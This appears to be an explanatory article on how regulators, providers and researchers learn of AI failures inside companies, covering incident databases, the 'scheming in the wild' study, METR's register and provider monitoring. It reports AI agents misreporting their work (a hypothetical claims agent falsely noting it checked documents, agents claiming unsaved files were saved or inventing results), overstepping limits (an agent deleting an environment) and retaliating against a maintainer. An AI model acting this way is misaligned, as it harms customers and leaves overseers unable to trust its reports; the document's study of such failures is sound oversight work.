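# How outsiders can learn about AI failures inside ordinary companies

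## What a private deployment is and why its failures stay inside the company

A private deployment is an AI system that runs inside an organisation's own operations, where outsiders cannot see its inputs, outputs or actions. Banks use such systems to screen payments, hospitals to draft clinical notes and law firms to review contracts. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and its business is usually something other than AI. The provider is the company that develops the underlying model and supplies it, directly or through a cloud service. A failure is any harmful or unintended result of the system's operation, whatever the cause.

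When an AI model mishandles files in a company's back office, the evidence stays on the company's own computers, and the company decides who may see it. Many other AI failures happen in public, as when a driverless car hits a cyclist in front of witnesses or someone shares a screenshot of a chatbot's insult. Regulators, AI providers and researchers might still learn about private failures in several ways: public databases of AI incidents, the provider's monitoring of customer traffic, the supervisors that already oversee banks or hospitals, legal duties to report, employees who speak up, and voluntary reporting schemes. How much each can reveal depends on where the information gets lost before it reaches outsiders.

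### Who is involved and what each can see

A home insurer, for example, might buy a claims agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The software vendor that built the agent does not make models, so it rents one from a provider through a cloud company that resells access. The agent reads each claim and its attachments, compares them with the policy, and then pays the claim, passes it to a human handler or closes it. Sometimes it closes a valid claim for lack of evidence without opening the plumber's invoice that the customer attached, then writes in the file that it has checked all documents. This failure counts as misbehaviour because the model acted against its instructions and misreported what it did.

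The customer sees a rejection letter, which might not reveal that software made the decision. The customer also can't tell whether the same thing happened to anyone else.

The insurer has far more evidence. Its systems hold the claim, the invoice, the file note, any later complaint and, if it keeps them, the transcripts, which record every prompt, reply and action in the agent's sessions. It can also ring the plumber. But a supervisor who skims the file reads that the agent checked everything, and the insurer bought the agent so that staff would not have to open the attachments.

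The vendor wrote the agent's instructions and may receive error logs or transcripts, depending on the contract. If it serves ten insurers, it could in principle spot a pattern that looks like bad luck at each of them, though it usually will not learn how a claim turned out. The cloud reseller carries the traffic and sends the bills, and has little reason to read the content. The provider may receive telemetry (data about the use of its model), ranging from request counts to full transcripts. Under a zero data retention contract, it keeps no prompts or replies after processing a request. Even a full transcript would show the provider only that the agent never opened the invoice, not whether the claim was valid.

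*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that signs of an incident can be scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, so that no single party sees them all. Providers can also alter a system without notifying deployers, as *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes, so the insurer may not know that anything changed in the week the wrong closures began. People tend to complain to the company they dealt with directly, which for a wrongly closed claim is the insurer. In a European Commission poll cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%.

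### The path from a failure to an outsider

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to exist and survive, the record has to reach someone who reports it, and the database has to pick the report up and find it within scope. Outsiders do not always need a database, so the last two conditions can be merged into a simpler one: that they can read the report. The share of failures that outsiders observe is then a product:

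share observed = P(noticed) × P(attributed) × P(recorded) × P(reported) × P(readable)

Each probability applies only to the failures that got through every earlier step, so the product is exact even if the steps are not independent. The table follows 1,000 wrong closures at the imaginary insurer, and all its numbers are invented.

| Step | At the insurer | Invented probability | Closures left |
|---|---|---|---|
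| It happens | The agent closes a valid claim without opening the invoice | | 1,000 |
| Someone notices | A customer complains, or a handler reopens the file | 0.30 | 300 |
| Someone attributes it to the AI | The complaints team rules out a clerk's error or a bad upload | 0.50 | 150 |
| Someone records it | A written account exists and survives | 0.60 | 90 |
| Someone reports it | The account, or news of it, leaves the company | 0.05 | 4.5 |
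| Outsiders can read the report | The recipient publishes or shares it | 0.50 | 2.25 |

Outsiders learn of about two closures in a thousand. Doubling any one of the five probabilities would double that figure, but some can rise much more than others. The probability of reporting could rise twentyfold, from 0.05 to 1, and outsiders would then learn of 45 closures in a thousand. Of the other 955, 700 would be cases that nobody noticed.

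Different failures also pass through the funnel at very different rates, which distorts what outsiders see. Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at its various stages "compound multiplicatively". A US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral is very likely to end up in a database. Their example of the other extreme is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone ever naming the pattern. Suppose the insurer's agent also sends ten abusive messages to customers, and that these pass the five steps with (again invented) probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. Outsiders would hear of about two abusive messages and two wrong closures, and might well conclude that the problems were equally common, when wrong closures were a hundred times as common.

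Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If each of the thousand closures had an independent chance of coming to light, the probability that at least one would is about 90%, and one might be enough to start an inquiry. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though, because the insurer probably makes a single decision about whether to tell anyone, and that decision covers every file. However, one closure that someone traces properly can lead the insurer to search for the rest.

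Each route open to outsiders helps with particular steps. Incident databases, public collections compiled mostly from news reports and submissions, help only at the last step, by making existing reports easier to find. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs one that draws on a platform processing over 150,000 news articles a day, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A wrong closure that no journalist has heard of cannot enter it. Monitoring by the provider doesn't depend on the insurer noticing a failure and identifying its cause, but the provider can miss incidents too. The AI company Anthropic's first scan missed one of four, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026). The provider must also decide whether to tell anybody what it finds.

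An insurance supervisor can demand files and complaint logs, which affects both recording and reporting, but what it learns may stay confidential. A reporting duty, a legal obligation to tell an authority about a defined kind of event within a set time, is meant to raise the 0.05 reporting rate directly. With perfect compliance, the authority in the example would receive 90 reports. The duty would not by itself reveal the 910 closures that went unnoticed, were not traced to the agent or were not written down. Employees who talk to a regulator or a journalist bypass the company's decision to stay quiet, and can describe things that were never written down. Voluntary schemes are designed to make reporting safe and easy enough for the company or its staff to choose it.

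Pressure on one step can also change another. For example, a company that expects outsiders to obtain its records has a reason to keep fewer of them.

### Why companies keep quiet

Some failures get the deployer's attention because they cost it money immediately. The insurer's wrong closures don't, at least for a while, because they save it money: each is a claim it does not pay. If the insurer discovers the problem, it has to weigh what a written account might cost.

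Companies' most concrete fear is being sued. In US civil cases, each side can require the other to hand over relevant internal documents before trial, a procedure called discovery. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections of AI failures. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that an honest, detailed account of how an AI system caused harm is exactly what a plaintiff's lawyer would like to find. As a result, he argues, the companies best placed to understand failures are also the most reluctant to document them.

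A lawsuit against the US health insurer UnitedHealth gives an idea of how many records can stay inside a company. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), before the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny medical cover in violation of their insurance agreements. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, wholly or partly, the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The companies asked for more time because the records spanned nearly a decade, and the judge gave them until 29 April to produce tens of thousands of documents (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*).

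These are allegations, not findings, but the order shows that a court can compel disclosure about a private deployment that no database could reach. The order came long after the families sued in November 2023, as Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, and the documents go to the plaintiffs, not to the public. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, read the order as a sign that courts may force companies to disclose how such tools work.

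The best evidence of how companies react to that prospect comes from cyberattacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. US law shields from discovery both confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice and documents that a party prepares in anticipation of litigation. Companies therefore often put a lawyer in charge of the whole response to an attack. According to the interviews, some lawyers told investigators not to recommend better defences, limited who inside the company could learn the conclusions, and refused to give written material to insurers, regulators or the police. Law firms increasingly told investigators not to write a final report at all.

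This makes failures less likely to be recorded as well as less likely to be reported, and the company itself learns less. Interviews cannot establish how often this happens, but Schwarcz and colleagues also cite the security firm CrowdStrike, which said that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, sees no reason why companies would treat AI failures differently. The temptation to keep them private may even be greater, since a hacked company can blame the hacker, while an insurer whose agent wrote false notes has no one as easy to blame. But many AI failures are small, and engineers will fix them without involving a lawyer. McGregor observes that many companies keep user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which he calls "incident analogues". So the insurer may hold a fair amount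 of evidence under headings that don't mention harm or AI, and could honestly answer a request for its "AI incidents" with a short list.

The law firm Shumaker defends this practice in *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*. It insists that the purpose of privilege is to allow candid analysis, not to hide adverse facts, and warns that unprotected reports are "prime targets" for regulators, private plaintiffs and shareholders. Keeping reports privileged is probably sound advice for any single client, but much of the resulting harm falls on other companies and their customers.

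The insurer has other reasons to stay silent. News of false file notes would damage its reputation, even with customers who have never had a claim closed. If it also handles claims for corporate clients, its contracts may promise human review, and an admission could lead to refunds or the loss of the account. It may also fear its regulator. Wei and Heim point out that a voluntary scheme meant for learning will not work if companies report directly to an agency that can fine them. The insurer would also gain almost nothing from reporting, because the report would mainly help rivals that use the same agent, while it would carry all of the risk itself. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared pool of incident data. Eight years later, he writes that this has not happened in the way he hoped.

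Securities law is one of the few areas where companies must write publicly about their AI risks. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 publicly known AI incidents to the US filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. Filings had mentioned the relevant type of risk beforehand in 24% of cases where the company had only deployed the system, compared with 58% where it had provided the system. The 1.7% can't be used to estimate how often companies report private failures, because all these incidents were already public. It also doesn't prove concealment, because companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A few hundred unpaid plumbing claims at a large insurer would probably not meet that standard.

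### What counts as an incident

Even a completely candid insurer would have to decide which events to report, and the two best-known definitions of an incident differ on this. Much of the difference concerns near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played an important part. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as near harm if the system helped start a chain of events that could easily have ended in harm and something independent of the system stopped it. A factory robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power therefore counts, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. Potential harms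 that have not yet led to such an event are classified separately as "issues". The database records only publicly documented allegations, so it excludes undisclosed failures.

The OECD's definition requires actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, list harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss under property. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is a "hazard", and near misses belong there. Applied to the insurer, the definitions come out roughly like this:

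| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The agent closes a valid claim and the customer goes unpaid | Incident | Incident |
| A clerk looking for something else spots the closure before the letter goes out | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| The insurer's routine quality check catches it | Probably an issue | Hazard |
| The agent falsely notes that it checked the documents, but the claim was invalid anyway | Probably an issue | Hazard |

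The quality check is a borderline case. Atherton and McGregor treat human operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system, so a reviewer whose job is to catch such errors looks more like a built-in safeguard than an outside intervention. The false note on an invalid claim is the same misbehaviour as in the harmful cases, and anyone studying the model's behaviour would want to know about it, but neither definition counts it as an incident. Most laws that require companies to report "serious incidents" define them even more narrowly.

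Counting near misses could change the totals a great deal. Wei and Heim, who include them in their working definition, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI failures in companies follow a similar pattern, a record of harm alone leaves out most of the chances to learn of a fault before it hurts anyone.

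The public record has nothing like those proportions. When Mengesha and colleagues consulted the OECD's monitor in 2026, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, fewer than six hazards for every ten incidents, even though the OECD counts much more than near misses as hazards. The comparison is rough because hospital staff report on their own wards while the monitor depends on journalists, but that difference probably explains most of the gap. Hospitals have a procedure for recording mistakes caught in time, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. When a handler catches a wrong closure before the letter goes out, no customer goes unpaid and complains, and no journalist will hear of it.

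## The view that public evidence can reveal enough

Outsiders might be able to learn how a company's AI model fails by studying failures that are already public. This research doesn't require the company's consent, a new law or access to private data, so a company that dislikes the findings can't stop it by withdrawing cooperation.

The strongest argument for this view is that ordinary companies use the same few models as programmers and the general public. If a model tends to report work it has not done, it will probably do so for an insurer as well as for a hobbyist, and the hobbyist is free to publish the evidence. In effect, a very large number of people are testing the insurer's model, though without the insurer's instructions, files or customers.

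How much outsiders can learn from public evidence depends on what they want to know. The public record often shows that a kind of failure can happen, since one well-documented case is enough. It is a poor guide to how often the failure happens, because estimating that requires knowing both the number of failures and how much people used the system. It also seldom reveals whether the failure is happening at a particular insurer, bank or hospital, which takes evidence from that organization.

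### How the public collections gather cases

People submit published reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Editors review each report, group those about the same event under one incident number, and record who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025. By 21 September 2026, incident numbers had reached 1,697. Richards and colleagues also found that a handful of people, mostly current or former editors, had submitted hundreds of reports, while most submitters had sent only one.

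Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) starts the batch for November 2025 to January 2026 at number 1,254. The batch Atherton describes for May to July 2026 ends at 1,618, so the editors added 365 incidents to the database in nine months. But these numbers partly depend on how much time the editors had. For example, one entry from September 2026 concerns a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest a local television station had reported in October 2022. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute a dip in reports in 2022 to limited data collection and warn that nobody can extrapolate the total number of incidents from the database.

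The OECD's monitor uses software to find and sort news stories. It labels each event by business function, industry, type of harm and the system's degree of autonomy, so a researcher can look specifically for failures in accounting or customer service. In late September 2026 the OECD reported a total of about 17,991 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the number in the AI Incident Database. Automatic collection and the inclusion of hazards probably explain much of the difference. The total also depends on what the software treats as one event. In August 2026, news outlets reported that a research project had recorded over 300 cases in a single month of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or escaping their users' control. The monitor covers all of these cases in one entry, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

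The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works much like the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit cases, editors review them, and most of the material comes from general and trade news. Richards and colleagues studied only the AI Incident Database because the structure of its data was more suitable, but they considered its data representative of the core data in both.

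MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database. Language models read the reports and classify each incident by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers. On its website, MIT says the tool agrees with the experts about as much as two experts agree with each other, and cautions that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

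The tracker is useful here mainly for showing what kinds of incidents are on record. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, according to MIT. From 2021 to 2025, the share involving fraud, scams and manipulation grew each year, while the share attributed to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. A claims agent's failure to open invoices would probably belong in the second category. All four collections draw mainly on news coverage, so most of their gaps are the same.

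### Searching users' posts

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched the social network X instead of relying on journalists. Programmers often post screenshots there of what their AI tools have done. The researchers looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals the developer or user did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop.

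The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. To match, a post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting either scheming or a reaction such as shock, and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A cheap language model then removed the obviously irrelevant posts, under instructions to keep borderline ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, with an ordinary mistake being a less likely explanation.

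| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The study's 183,420 posts are those that passed a deliberately lenient filter, although the abstract calls them transcripts. Only about one in 200 later scored 5 or more. To merge duplicates, software grouped posts with similar wording, then joined groups if their texts were similar enough and they described the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days. The researchers checked 14 viral stories by hand.

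They also tested the scoring on 52 posts, using two human experts and nine language models. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at a respectable 0.77. However, 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so the researchers would have reported only 182 if they had required a score of at least 6. The total therefore depends heavily on how strict the scorer was. The trend is less sensitive to this, because the same model applied the same rules throughout.

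The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so more complaining about AI cannot explain the whole increase. Models may have become more likely to misbehave, or users may have started posting better evidence. More people may also have switched from chatbots, which can only give bad advice about a file, to agents, which can delete it. If the share of users working with agents roughly tripled, incidents would outpace discussion by about this much even if the agents behaved exactly as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list new agent tools and models from those months, and accept that their method cannot separate these causes.

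The individual cases are probably more valuable than the trend. In one, a coding agent twice told a user that it had saved their files when it had not, and the user lost the data. In another, an AI admitted inventing results, including dates and profits, for trading-strategy tests it had never run. Both closely resemble the claims agent's note that it has checked all documents. Both cases occurred in ordinary use, without a researcher trying to provoke them, so it is hard to dismiss such behaviour as something that happens only in the laboratory.

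A few of the cases come from inside companies. According to the study, an agent called Kiro at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on and caused a 13-hour outage, though the full details are not public. The highest-scoring incident, the only one to reach 8, involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. That case became public easily because the maintainer did not work for the agent's owner and wrote about it on his own blog.

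Under the scoring rules, the model must treat doubtful cases as mundane errors, and a clear mundane error scores only 1. This is sensible for a study of scheming, but it is an important drawback here because many failures at banks and hospitals will be mundane errors. If the insurer's agent closed valid claims because it misread a policy, the method would discard the evidence even if someone posted it.

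The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs the search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), which cites findings shared with The Guardian. Eastern Eye puts the total for 2026 at over 1,600 and reports that software developers posted most of them. But the original study had found 319 incidents in the month to 12 March. If the Observatory still counts the same way, June fell well below that level, and the steep rise of the first five months did not continue steadily.

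Shaffer Shane and colleagues also point out that posts can alert researchers within minutes, whereas the EU's AI Act allows companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. This speed matters most for a sudden, spectacular failure. The insurer's wrong closures could go on for months before anyone had something to post.

### METR's register

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a much smaller and more detailed list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In June 2026 it contained 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR grades each case on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception, meaning what it did to hide this. The grades depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five its actions could have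 fooled the user even on a closer look.

None of the agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is good news for a deployer that keeps transcripts and has someone read them, but it does not help an outsider without access to them.

The register's sources weaken the claim that public evidence needs no company's consent. METR found 18 of the incidents in its own tests, for which it needed access to models. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies in a METR assessment supplied the last two anonymously. Most of the evidence from outside METR's tests therefore exists because AI developers chose to publish it. No retailer or hospital publishes anything like a system card about its own agents. METR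 warns that there may be much worse incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

### When private work ends up in public

Court filings are the best example of private AI use leaving public traces. A lawyer can draft a brief with a chatbot in private, but then has to file it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The opposing lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge described what had happened in a published decision.

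Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about invented citations and other false material from AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and has grown since. Many entries involve people who represented themselves, and those reveal nothing about law firms. The rest show how private failures can come to light without whistleblowers or reporting duties, even though the lawyers would have preferred to keep quiet.

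The method works because of an unusual combination of circumstances: the work becomes public, and an opponent gains by finding fault with it. Anyone with access to a legal library can check within minutes whether a case exists, and the judge can order the lawyer to explain. But the method covers only a small part of what law firms do with AI. A firm that uses a model to review contracts can miss an important clause without any court seeing the result. Even in briefs, a real case that the model has misdescribed is harder to spot than one that doesn't exist.

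Similar evidence has appeared in some other trades. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after a university researcher noticed references to nonexistent works. Earlier that year the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list on which most of the books did not exist, and readers soon noticed. Both texts were public, so anyone could check them. If Deloitte had written the same report for a private client, probably only that client could have found the errors.

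Further from publishing, the traces get thinner:

| Work done with AI | What outsiders can see | Who could spot an error | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court briefs | The brief and the judge's decision | Opposing lawyers, the judge | Advice, contract review, errors caught before filing |
| Consultants' reports | Reports that the client publishes | Academics, journalists | Reports for private clients |
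| Clinical notes | The patient's own record, on request | The patient | Errors in notes that the patient never reads |
| Insurance claims | The customer's own letter | The customer | The file note, and the same error in other files |
| Payment screening | A blocked payment | The person whose payment was blocked | Criminal payments that the system let through |

An Australian case shows what it takes for an error in a clinical note to become public. A patient agreed to let an AI tool transcribe her appointment with a urologist, and the tool falsely wrote in her medical record that she used illegal drugs. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported the story in August 2026, and it is now number 1,695 in the AI Incident Database. The error was alarming and personal, and the patient was willing to speak to a journalist. A wrong dose of a routine medicine in the same record might have attracted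 no attention.

Payment screening is the hardest case in the table. Customers complain when a bank's screening system wrongly blocks their payments. When the system wrongly lets a criminal's payment through, the criminal has no reason to complain, and the victim may never learn which bank handled the money. Public evidence will therefore make such a system look too strict even if its more serious fault is being too lax.

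### What the public record leaves out

Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that news coverage favours failures that are novel, emotional or deadly, and offer their own method as a remedy. They found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had identified on X. Their search certainly added cases, but the small overlap also means there are probably many more failures that neither project has found. Because the two projects look for different things, the overlap can't be used to estimate how many.

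Posts on X over-represent programmers, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the posts are likely to under-represent uses in healthcare, education and government. They also note that confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts. The handler at the insurer would have to publish a customer's claim file to show what the agent had done, and would very likely lose the job. Some posts may also be fake, because screenshots, unlike shared chatbot links, are easy to doctor. The researchers reply that Britain's Yellow Card scheme for side effects of medicines accepts unverified reports from patients and is still useful. That is a fair defence of using the posts to look for patterns, but a supervisor could hardly act against a named company because of a single post.

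Companies rarely fill the gaps in the public account. The AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, hoping to learn what had gone wrong. Richards and colleagues found that by March 2025 only 48 of the 962 incidents had one, and that the rate for new incidents since tagging began was 5.8%. Some responses may only acknowledge the incident, so even fewer must contain a useful explanation. Such explanations matter because news reports seldom contain enough technical detail for another company to avoid the same mistake. Richards and colleagues mention one exception, the first death of a pedestrian in a crash with a self-driving vehicle. A later study identified 24 sources of risk in that case, but it could draw on reports by official investigators with powers that journalists lack.

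Richards and colleagues still defend the database, but for a different reason than its founders gave. They argue that it shows how society reacts to AI failures, including which victims get an answer, so a company's silence is also evidence. This is a good reason to keep the database, though it applies only to failures that are already public.

A deeper problem is the lack of data on how much people use a system. Without it, nobody can tell whether more incidents mean the system is more dangerous or just more popular. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) could test how much this matters because California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The paper compared those reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019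 to February 2025.

The two series were only weakly related. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.20. When the researchers used each series to judge whether the problem was rare, growing or under control in a given month, the two judgments agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the cars drove more miles, so the rate per mile appeared to fall, but that decline was not statistically significant.

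This weakens the view, because a database built on news should easily capture self-driving crashes. They happen on public roads, and journalists are very interested in them. If the public record tracks even these crashes so badly, it is unlikely to do better with claims files.

In this study, McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, and his co-authors argue that the data are still useful if experts interpret the reports instead of feeding the counts into a formula. By reading individual entries, they could identify Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023 as turning points, without looking at the state's figures. The argument is persuasive for self-driving cars, but there were only a few operators, concentrated in one state, and everyone knew who they were. An expert on claims agents has no such list, because most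 insurers don't publish which decisions they have handed to AI, let alone how many files the agent handles each month.

Recent reporting on AI companies suggests how far the public record can lag behind what a company knows. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, reports that OpenAI spoke of "dozens" of incidents involving its agents in September 2026. Within days, the news site Axios reported that leading AI companies were examining tens of thousands. Most of these are not known to have caused real harm, and a company investigating its own agents will count many trivial events. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most closely watched companies in the world, while a regional insurer has no journalists assigned to it.

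Back-office failures are scarce in all these collections. Of the five newest incidents on the AI Incident Database's front page on 21 September 2026, two involved police officers misusing licence-plate readers, one a man who made sexual images of a neighbour, and one a knife attacker who had used ChatGPT for planning. The fifth, the false entry in the Australian patient's record, was the only one in which a tool failed in an organisation's everyday work. Five entries are a small sample, but they fit the tracker's broader finding that generated images, voices and videos dominate the record.

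The strongest argument for relying on public evidence is that the models are the same everywhere. If programmers keep catching a model claiming to have done work it has not done, an insurance supervisor doesn't need an example from an insurer before asking how insurers check their AI agents' notes. That seems right, and prompting such questions may be the best use of the public record. But the supervisor would still not know whether the problem affects one file in ten or one in a million at a given company, because the insurer's instructions, software and checks could make it much better or much worse than it is for programmers.

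Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe their method as one signal within a broader picture and write that the true rate of such behaviour is "impossible to determine without access to internal monitoring data from AI developers."

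## The view that model providers should watch for failures

Providers hold the monitoring data that Shaffer Shane and colleagues could not get. A few companies supply the models that run inside thousands of banks, hospitals, retailers and law firms, so a provider might notice the same fault at many customers before any single customer notices it. The provider also knows when it last changed the model and how many sessions the model has handled, which outsiders almost never know. If the fault lies in the model, the provider can fix it for everyone.

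The market is concentrated enough that model providers could realistically watch for failures. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company discussed a new monitoring system with a quarter of the hundred largest US companies and with every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Some of these companies may not use its models heavily, but few other outsiders are in touch with so many companies about their AI systems.

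### What only the provider could notice

Suppose 500 insurers each run a claims agent on the same model for 2,000 sessions a week. In one session in 10,000, the agent falsely notes that it has checked all documents. (The numbers are invented.) An update to the model then makes false notes five times as common. A typical insurer goes from one false note every five weeks to one a week. Even if its staff caught every one, they would have little reason to suspect the model. Across the 500 insurers, the total rises from 100 a week to 500.

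The provider would need software to find those notes among a million sessions. If the software catches every false note but also wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions, the weekly number of flags rises from about 10,100 to 10,500. Fewer than one flag in twenty is correct, so nobody would want to act on a single flag. But a total of that size typically varies by only about 100 by chance, so an increase of 400 stands out. At any one insurer, flags would rise from about 20 a week to 21, which is too small a change to notice.

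The provider still could not be sure of the cause. The update may have changed the model's writing style, and if that raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.04%, the number of flags would grow by the same 400. The simplest way to find out is to read some flagged sessions from before and after the update. In samples of 500 from each period, about 5 sessions would actually contain a false note before the update and about 24 after. But those sessions are customers' claims files, and most of the trouble in 2026 was over who may store and read such material.

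Seeing many sessions together helped in a real computer security case. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's threat report for September 2026 described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, each of which could have seen at most the attack on itself. In the operation, an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

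Monitoring by model providers works best for faults that begin with the model. If one insurer's confusing instruction leads its agent to close valid claims, the provider's total across all customers hardly changes.

### What reaches the provider

Most companies use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers. Those computers have to process each prompt to answer it, so they always receive the full text. The contract determines how long the provider keeps the text and who may look at it.

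By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law requires it or someone is at risk of harm. The logs may contain prompts, replies and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as possible cyberattacks. For about a month, then, OpenAI has nearly everything it would need to look for false file notes.

Under zero data retention, OpenAI leaves customers' content out of these logs. Companies need OpenAI's approval for this, and some of its services, including one for running agents, are not eligible. Software still checks each request as it arrives, but it cannot compare today's request with last week's. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention, so it may know that a classifier flagged a request but have no text to examine.

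The terms have exceptions. After giving written notice, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and let its staff read it. The company also keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them.

Many large companies buy models through a cloud company, which can change who sees the data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the differences for its most capable models. Amazon keeps the retained data if the customer uses its Bedrock service, and Google keeps it if the customer uses its agent platform. Anthropic keeps the data from a third service, which it runs on Amazon's cloud. Two insurers could therefore use the same model for the same work but have their records held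 by different companies. If false notes become more common at both insurers, it's possible that nobody will connect the two increases.

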